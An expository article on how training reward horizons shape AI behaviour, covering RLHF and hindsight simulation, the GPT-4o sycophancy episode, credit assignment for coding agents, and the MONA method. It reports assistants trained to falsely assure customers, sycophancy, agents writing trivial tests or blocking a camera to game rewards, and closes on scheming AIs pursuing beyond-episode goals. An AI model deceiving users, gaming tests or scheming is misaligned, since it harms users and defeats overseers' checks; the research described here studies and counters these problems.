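Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. Cooperation is therefore best if γ is above 0.5, but an agent with γ = 0 should learn to defect.

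With ordinary training at γ = 0, agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The loop scored each agent on its reward at a single step. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate.

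These agents could not plan ahead, since each policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. But an agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its latest reward is likely to be higher than that of an agent that usually defects. The outer loop therefore copies it. Because each single-step reward includes the effect of the previous action, selection favours agents whose past actions left them in a good position.

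Krueger and colleagues ran two further tests to separate possible causes. In the first, the outer loop instead maximised total reward over an interval, and agents learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. In the second, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, still with γ = 0. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, because it usually repeated its last action and so associated cooperating with the rewards that follow cooperation. This happened only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured cooperation.

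One remedy is to move each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level in most cases, but the smallest populations with the most frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news service. The researchers designed the simulation so that showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and people who liked their recommendations visited more often. The recommender's task was to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with this outer loop caused more change at the same level of accuracy. The simulation shows that an outer loop can exploit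 these effects on users, but does not measure how strong the effects are in real services.

Companies may run outer loops without thinking of them as training. If a team trains several recommenders to predict the next click and keeps the one with the most active users after three months, it selects for whatever influences users over three months, even though each recommender was trained on a much shorter horizon.

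### Comparison with a follow-up window

A reward horizon resembles a follow-up window because consequences after the cut-off carry no weight. If an episode truly ends at step 50, a reward at step 51 doesn't count, just as an arrest in month fourteen doesn't count under a 12-month label. Discounting alone is less strict than a fixed cut-off, as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out. It reduces the weight of later rewards but doesn't remove it. A yes/no label has no equivalent to discounting because it ignores timing within the window.

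The comparison fails because an agent's actions change what happens inside the window. A model that predicts arrests within twelve months cannot delay an arrest until month thirteen. Pardo and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent can push penalties past the end of the episode. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, which gives it 1 point immediately and then takes away 1 point at every later step. If the agent knows when the episode ends, its best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. Similarly, when their one-legged robot could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. It gained distance, and the resulting fall came too late to affect its reward.

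Extending a label from 12 to 24 months captures the arrest that the shorter label missed, but lengthening the episode only makes the agent jump later. Hiding the clock can help, although the agent may still infer the time from other clues, such as how far it has travelled. Treating the time limit as an interruption rather than a real ending is more reliable, provided the agent has learned how much reward it loses in the trap. The return from jumping is then 1 − γ/(1 − γ), which is negative whenever γ is above 0.5. This analysis covers only the behaviour that training rewards, and an agent might still learn a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes later than any its rewards depend on.

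The agent's actions also determine which data it learns from, whereas a lender's records of old loans stay the same whatever window the lender chooses. An agent that always takes 1 point now may never discover that it could have had 10 by waiting. Some agents also control how long the window lasts. A language model's episode usually ends when the model stops writing, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, so training can change the episode's length.

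## Human feedback given before the consequences are known

A chat assistant's episode usually ends with the conversation, and its reward is based on people's opinions of what it wrote. Developers rely on opinions because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

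### A label that contains a forecast

A rater typically reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂, and training adjusts the scores until

P(rater prefers response 1) = 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

fits the recorded choices. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The assistant then trains on these scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A common algorithm called PPO repeatedly generates new responses and scores them. An alternative, DPO, leaves out the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the recorded pairs.

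The reward model is a predictor like those that courts and banks use, and its label is the rater's choice. The follow-up window closes when the rater answers, often within minutes. At that point, the rater doesn't yet know whether a recommended television has the promised features or whether a recommended diet will lead to weight loss. The rating is therefore a surrogate outcome based on the rater's forecast. The assistant's wording affects that forecast, so training can reinforce replies that make raters too optimistic.

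### How a false assurance wins the rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with simulated shopping assistants. They measured what the customer ended up with, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

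Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can see the prices, but has to ask the assistant about resolution.

| Choice | Price | 8K? | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | $1,000 | yes | 0.8 |
| Set B | $800 | yes | 1 |
| Set C | $500 | no | −1 |
| Buy nothing | | | 0 |

An honest assistant recommends set B. A dishonest one tells the customer that set C has 8K, and the customer leaves believing they have saved $300. A rater who compares the two conversations at this point will probably prefer the dishonest one, although its utility is −1 and the honest one's is 1. If none of the sets had 8K, the honest conversation would seem even worse to the rater, because the customer would leave without buying a set.

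This measure doesn't account for how much money the customer wasted or whether the shop accepts returns. But it depends only on what the customer bought, so an assistant can't increase it by raising the customer's expectations.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe the difference with two averages. Let s be the true state of the world, including the resolution of each television, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility that such a customer can expect in that world. Then

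foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the customer's beliefs about s,

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over a world model's beliefs about s.

A world model is a model that predicts outcomes. The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they buy. In the foresight value, it also determines how good the purchase looks.

If the assistant makes the customer 90% sure that set C has 8K, buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A world model with the correct specification gives a value of −1. Even an inaccurate model that assigns 8K a 20% probability gives −0.6, and nothing the assistant tells the customer can change it. The false assurance can still lead the customer to choose set C, but that choice now lowers the reward.

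Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the simulated outcomes can come from the assistant's own model, as long as the simulation does not take the conversation as input. The simulation's errors are then independent of what the assistant told the customer, which removes the assistant's incentive to mislead them.

### Training with simulated outcomes

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer makes a decision, and a world model generates the result. The rater then gives hindsight feedback by comparing the two conversations, knowing how each one turned out in the simulation.

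Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions and laptops. In every scenario, the customer chose between three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant could see this information, but the customer had to ask for it. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated 1,200 separate test scenarios.

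The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between the conversations. Under "partial hindsight", the rater learned only about the product the customer had bought. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
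|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. A rating of 0.97 is almost five stars out of five. A utility of −0.71 means between 71% and 86% of customers bought something that failed their one firm requirement, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback made average utility positive, though far below the maximum of 1.

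PPO with immediate feedback gave significantly lower utility than DPO. This may be because PPO keeps generating new responses, which gives it more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks. Immediate feedback also did some damage outside the training task. After the model was trained only on shopping with immediate feedback, its accuracy at spotting false answers in a question-answering test fell from 57% to 50%. With hindsight feedback, its accuracy was 58%.

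*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned. For the cheapest product in each scenario, it varied whether the assistant's information listed the requested feature as present, absent or unspecified. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told customers the product had the feature.

| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
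|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

There were equal numbers of each kind of scenario, so a customer who ignored the assistant would get a product that listed the feature one time in three. Before RLHF, 73% of the assistant's positive claims were about products that did list the feature. Afterwards only 39% were, which is little better than ignoring the assistant. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features worsened much less than its claims to customers. Training seems to have weakened the link between the model's information and its sales advice more than it weakened the model's ability to read a product description.

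### The study with real customers

In the original paper, Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
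|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received practically identical ratings before the outcome was known. A company comparing them by these end-of-chat ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that served customers better. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

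This is better evidence than the simulations because real people made the choices and gave the ratings. But there were only ten shopping scenarios, participants picked from a fixed set of questions, the assistants' replies had been generated in advance, and participants didn't have to live with the products they chose.

### Where simulated hindsight can fail

A rater who sees only how the purchased product turned out can't tell whether the customer missed a better one. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer who couldn't see prices needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three options had such racks, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and described it as the only suitable option. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. A rater would learn that the racks were adjustable,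 as promised, and would have no reason to mark the assistant down. The rater would need to see the outcomes of all three options to notice the omission.

The method also depends on the quality of the simulator. Liang and colleagues tested this by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated the outcomes and −0.71 with immediate feedback. So a weak simulator can be good enough, at least for predicting outcomes that depend on facts like whether a television has 8K. Predicting what happens to someone who follows advice about a divorce or a business loan is much harder.

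Independent errors in the simulator can still do harm. Suppose an extended warranty costs $40 and saves the average buyer $20 in repairs, but the simulator estimates the saving at $60. The assistant has no incentive to lie about this forecast. But the forecast counts each sale as a $20 gain, so the assistant earns a higher reward whenever it persuades someone to buy the warranty, even though the average buyer loses $20.

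Simulated raters may also judge differently from people. To check theirs, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. However, ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%, and the majority's preference doesn't show how many people disagreed.

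In a larger, less encouraging test, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to real users, compared with 92.7 when people were scored against each other. Simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. Simulated ratings were also too generous, and one leading model overestimated the overall score by 18% of the scale. If real customers are more suspicious than simulated ones, the simulations may exaggerate how well false assurances work, but they may also miss problems that would annoy real people.

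Some harms arrive after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. If rewards can vary by at most R per step, simulating N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) R/(1 − γ).

This limit shrinks exponentially as N grows, but sometimes slowly. With daily steps, γ = 0.999 and R = 1, it is 969 points after 30 days, 334 after three years and 26 after ten years, out of a possible 1,000. A one-month simulation therefore guarantees almost nothing for someone who cares about the next few years. The proof also assumes the simulated events are correct, and a simulator's errors can compound over a long forecast.

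Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex, multi-stage situations. The version published in July 2026 still tests the method on the same three advice tasks, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents harms that take months to appear.

### Thumbs-up ratings in deployed assistants

OpenAI had a public failure with short-term feedback in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

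The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which seemed favourable. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no formal evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

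OpenAI's account fits the theory well, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and neither post gives results for a version without the new signal. The company said it would start weighting long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help more with advice people later regret than with flattery they continue to enjoy.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Some users had discovered the consequences of a conversation before they rated it. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average in conversations that might lead people to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement or let the assistant make a personal decision for them.

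The ratings differed once there were signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values had ratings well below average. Some of these users, for instance, had sent a message that Claude drafted and later wrote that they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because most of them hadn't realised it was false.

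These comparisons are between different conversations, so they can't show how the same person would have rated a better reply. People who regret following advice may also never come back to rate it. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour such replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit these replies, generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more replies neither reduced the share of harmful ones nor raised it much. Short-term preferences therefore don't always produce the sharp decline seen in the shopping experiments, but this reward model did little to prevent the problem.

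### Rewarding the course of a conversation

Many systems use an even shorter window than a rating at the end of a chat, because they reward each reply separately. That penalises clarifying questions, which help only later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. For a reply m, a conversation so far h and a user's goal g, the reward is

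MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, future turns | g)].

A simulated user continues the same conversation several times, and training uses the average score of the results. The score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. To save computing time, the simulation runs for at most w further turns. Setting w = 0 gives an ordinary immediate reward.

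In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply is a full program that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. Another is a question about which method the user prefers. The program gets a higher reward for helpfulness because it looks more complete, but with w = 2 or 3, the question gets a much higher reward because the user's answer leads to correct code.

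Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The table shows the version that used DPO during live simulated conversations.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on future turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
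| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The headline improvement of 18.5% is the average relative gain over the middle column, and the absolute gains are two to four points. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

The model also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

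Looking ahead to the end of the conversation wouldn't by itself catch the false assurance about the television, because the customer is still happy when the chat ends. A reward based on satisfaction would favour the lie at any value of w. CollabLLM's reward can catch wrong answers in maths and code because it also checks them against known solutions, but advice about someone's life has no known solution to check it against.

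The quality of the simulated user also matters here. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulators, rewarding each conversation as a whole. They asked 283 people to compare the assistants. An assistant trained with a language model instructed to act like a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is not a detectable improvement. One trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

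CollabLLM used a role-playing simulator and still did better with real people. Its tasks were narrower and its reward included known solutions, which may have made a realistic simulated user less important. Suh and colleagues likewise found the largest differences between simulators in open-ended work such as creative writing, and no significant difference in maths or coding.

It is also unclear how to tell whether a simulator is good without training an assistant on it. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a small simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages scored 62.0 for resemblance, well below the best general-purpose models. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model in a similar way and got the better assistant. The tasks differed, so the results don't directly conflict, but the simulator with the highest resemblance score may not be the most useful for training.

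A single reward for a long conversation also does little to show which reply earned it. *MIMESIS* (2026) gives more detailed feedback by using the simulated user's thoughts and reactions to write coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from these notes during training but sees only the ordinary conversation when it replies. If a simulated customer still believes that the television has 8K, the notes would contain no complaint about it.

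## Rewarding agents on long tasks

A conversation with a chat assistant usually ends within minutes, but a coding agent may search files, edit them and run tests for hours or days before anyone can judge the result. The agent's developers can reward the final result, each step, or both.

The main reward for agents that fix software bugs is usually whether the tests pass at the end. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this reward wherever a project has tests, with other signals used only to supplement it.

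### Why a single late reward is hard to learn from

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and then fails the tests. If the only reward comes at the end, training makes all 100 actions less likely, including the good ones. After a successful run, it makes every action more likely, including mistakes that the agent later corrected. *SCOPE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such actions are on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In successful runs, 29.8% of the actions were errors, and in failed runs, 42.4% were correct.

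These errors in credit average out over many attempts, because good actions appear more often in successful runs than bad ones do. But longer tasks need more attempts. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same correct action can be followed by success in one attempt and failure in the next, depending on what the agent does afterwards. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives an upper bound on the resulting noise that is proportional to the number of steps, so a task twice as long may need twice as many attempts per update.

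That calculation assumes that the average update does not shrink as tasks get longer, but it does if one wrong step ruins the whole task. *h1* (2025) shows that the ratio of signal to noise in an update is then roughly proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts and s is the probability that the agent gets every step right. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, s is 12% for a 20-step task and 0.5% for a 50-step task. The agent would need about 24 times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal from the longer task. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so this is close to a worst case.

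Noise can slow training, and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) also links noise to sudden, very large updates after which training collapses.

### Giving credit to individual steps

Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes it as central to training them. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, keep the final reward and add credit for visible progress. Their training tasks come from real projects, so the data show which files a correct fix involves, which failing tests it should repair and which passing tests it must not break. At every point in a run, the method calculates a potential Φ, which measures progress like the potentials described earlier:

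Φ = 0.05 × (share of relevant files found) + 0.2 × (share of target tests fixed − penalty for broken tests).

A file counts as 0.2 found when its path appears in search results, and as fully found once the agent has read it. The penalty is 0.1 if any test that used to pass now fails, plus half the share of such tests that fail. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted commands, the credit for step t is

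ΔΦ_t + 0.2 × (0.9 ΔΦ_{t+1} + 0.9² ΔΦ_{t+2} + …),

where ΔΦ_t is the change in potential at that step. The second part passes some credit back to earlier steps, because a correct edit often depends on having found the right code first.

Suppose a task has one relevant file, four target tests and 100 tests that already pass.

| Step | Change in potential | Credit, including later steps |
|---|---|---|
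| A search lists the file | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| The agent opens the file | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| An edit fixes two target tests but breaks one other | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| A second edit repairs the broken test | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Training adds this credit to a score for the whole run. That score is the run's result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the average result of the other attempts at the same task. If this run failed and half of the others succeeded, every step gets −0.5, and the step credit raises opening the right file to −0.44. The final result still has more influence than the step credit, which separates better steps from worse ones within a run. Step credit matters most when every attempt fails, because the score for the whole run is then zero and the agent would otherwise learn nothing about solving the task.

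The next table shows the share of real software problems the agents solved in each of two sets. GRPO is a standard method that uses only the final reward.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per task, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| SWE-MILE without progress credit | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |

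The third row is the fairest comparison, because SWE-MILE differs from GRPO in other ways too. In that comparison, credit for progress seems to have added about 4 to 5 percentage points and avoided most of the extra turns. Credit for tests contributed more than credit for finding files, but setting its weight too high made the agent worse. Running the tests after each edit, in a separate copy of the project, added only about two seconds to an attempt.

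Other methods use different sources of credit for individual steps. *TRACE* (2026) trains agents to search for information. It estimates how much closer each search brought the agent to an answer, and still checks the final answer. In SCOPE, the agent reviews its own attempts, identifies the steps it got wrong and trains only on corrections to those steps. It succeeded at 99.2% of simulated household tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, although it also received a bonus for finishing quickly.

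### Costs that appear after the tests pass

Better credit assignment does not lengthen the training horizon. SWE-MILE's rewards all come from tests and files that exist during the episode.

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests gets the same reward whether or not its work causes problems later. Suppose a shop asks an agent to add discount codes to its website. The agent copies the checkout code, changes a few lines and passes the tests. Six months later the tax rules change, and a developer updates one copy but misses the other. A year later, an attacker finds that the discount field accepts negative prices. Customers may also find the codes confusing and never use them.

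Several benchmarks from 2026 measure the first kind of harm by making agents build on their own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets new requirements but cannot see the tests. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files and later adds other languages, so code written only for Python has to change.

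No model completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because an early mistake can carry forward into every later stage. When the researchers ignored tests from earlier stages, the figure was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run projects. The comparison is rough, because the agents were adding whole features to small, new programs and many of the human projects were mature. Telling GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid cut its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model then passed only 9.2% of stages. Similar instructions improved code from start to finish for only one of the three models tested.

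The ranking of agents can depend on how much weight the score gives to later results. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks from real projects, covering an average of 233 days of development. One agent compares the current code with the version the human developers eventually reached and writes up to five requirements. A second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The score is a weighted average of progress after each round, with weight γⁱ on round i. A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight, which is the reverse of discounting.

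Suppose agent A scores 0.5 in each of three rounds and agent B scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With γ = 1, all rounds count equally and A wins by 0.50 to 0.47. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before, and B wins by 0.57 to 0.50. When Chen and colleagues raised γ, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the rankings, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climbed. They suspect that the companies' training methods explain this, but had no data on them. Most of the 20 models broke at least one test that had been passing in more than three quarters of the tasks, though newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

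### Messy code or failed tests

Neither benchmark shows why agents do worse over time. Later requirements may be harder, or the agent's own earlier code may be harder to build on. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by running the same later task twice. In one run the agent started from code that human developers had written for the earlier tasks, and in the other from its own. The study used 100 sequences of three changes, five coding systems and two models. The table gives the share of later tasks after which the new tests and all the earlier ones passed.

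| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs of runs | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row is automatic, because an agent that inherits a failing test must make it pass to count as successful, even though nobody asked it to. But in these cases agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often. When their earlier code passed its tests, they did about as well as with the developers' code.

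Most of the later problems in this study therefore came from faults that the benchmark's hidden tests could have detected as soon as the agent finished the earlier change. Training on better tests would address these faults without a longer horizon. Similarly, in prediction models, choosing a better event to predict often matters more than using a longer window.

That conclusion may not hold over years of work. The changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and three of them may be too few for clumsy code to cause trouble. Some problems also never affect whether an agent succeeds. In three cases, *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that outdated instructions could make agents do extra work without lowering their success rate. None of these benchmarks measures security faults or benefit to users, and they all test finished agents instead of training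 agents on later results.

### When later rewards reinforce the wrong step

A developer could extend the episode so that the reward for the first change also depends on tests of the next few. This would make learning noisier, for the reasons given above. A longer episode also gives an agent more chances to influence the scores of its later work.

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that removes this incentive. It reinforces each step using that step's own reward plus an approval score, without using rewards from later steps. An overseer, either a person or another model, sets the approval score by predicting how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

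Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, acting as an agent that writes tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The agent first wrote ten tests, and another copy of the model scored whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The agent then wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

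The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It could have called Python's sorting function, but the eight extra characters would have lowered its reward by 0.016 points. Later in training, its code often just returned a fixed answer. This agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. The MONA agent also tried writing trivial tests during training but did not learn to do so.

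The ordinary agent also had a reward for its first step, so step rewards alone do not prevent this problem. A simplified version of the choice, in which the overseer does value coverage, shows why.

| First step | Approval | Reward for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write easy tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Write thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training reinforces the first step according to the sum of the rewards from both steps, so it favours easy tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward, which is 0.5 for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, so it favours thorough tests. In the second step, both methods train the agent to pass whatever tests it has, but passing thorough tests requires better code. A discount factor below 0.75 would also favour thorough tests here, but this threshold depends on the rewards. If the code reward after thorough tests were only 0.2, the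 discount factor would have to be below 0.375.

Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this artificial setup probably affected what the model explored. In their two other test settings, ordinary training again led to cheating and MONA prevented it, except when the approval score came from running the task forward to see what happened.

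### What MONA gives up

That exception conflicts with hindsight feedback, because an agent can learn to steer the simulated outcome that its approval depends on. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to base approval on forecasts and use other methods to catch deception within a single step.

An overseer's approval is a good training signal only to the extent that the overseer can foresee the consequences of the agent's actions. If the overseer had given easy tests 0.8 and thorough ones 0.5, the agent would have learned to write easy tests under MONA. In principle, an overseer could also give lower scores to code that will be hard to maintain, without waiting years for the problems to appear. But the overseer would have to know which signs predict those problems. Pan and colleagues examined six properties of agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none clearly predicted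 when a change would hinder the next task. Only 36 changes did so, and the study could have missed real effects with so few cases.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, and that developers can use slow, expensive forecasts during training, such as a research team's. They also prove that an agent can do better than its overseer's own strategy. If approval equals the future reward an expert would get after each action, an agent that always picks the best-scoring action does at least as well as the expert. However, a more powerful forecaster may recognise that a trick will earn a high reward and approve it for that reason.

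MONA also fails to reward good plans that nobody recognises as good. In its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught it that move. Losing such moves would bring no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward can be wrong, a plan that experts cannot follow may be brilliant or may exploit a fault in the reward, and MONA gives up the brilliant plans to avoid the exploits. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most cheating.

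Finally, whoever trains the agent has to decide what counts as a step. For an agent that works for days, a step could be one command, one edit or a whole afternoon's work. The choice matters because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the coding experiment, the agent could still have written code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which means more judgements on a long task. An intermediate version of MONA also counts rewards from the next few steps, which tends to improve performance but leaves more room for cheating.

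Even when the steps are well chosen, MONA only removes an incentive to cheat. An agent may still cheat because of what it learned in other training or because it has a goal that extends beyond the episode.

The evidence so far comes from short or simple tasks. The language-model experiments had two steps each. The third setting is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined this setting using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. In that data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. This confirms the published result, but it does not come from a new training run.

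Heath then replaced the perfect approval score with one that a model had learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little.

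## Whether learned goals reach past the training horizon

Discount factors, time limits and approval scores control which consequences affect an agent's reward, but they don't fully determine which consequences the agent will try to bring about after training. Suppose an agent is trained to collect gold coins in a simulated world, in episodes of ten minutes. It might learn to pursue as many coins as possible within those ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. If nothing it does in an episode affects how many coins it can collect later, both goals lead to the same actions and therefore the same reward.

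The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this example in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, because its good behaviour in training has to serve some outcome after the episode ends.

### Two meanings of "episode"

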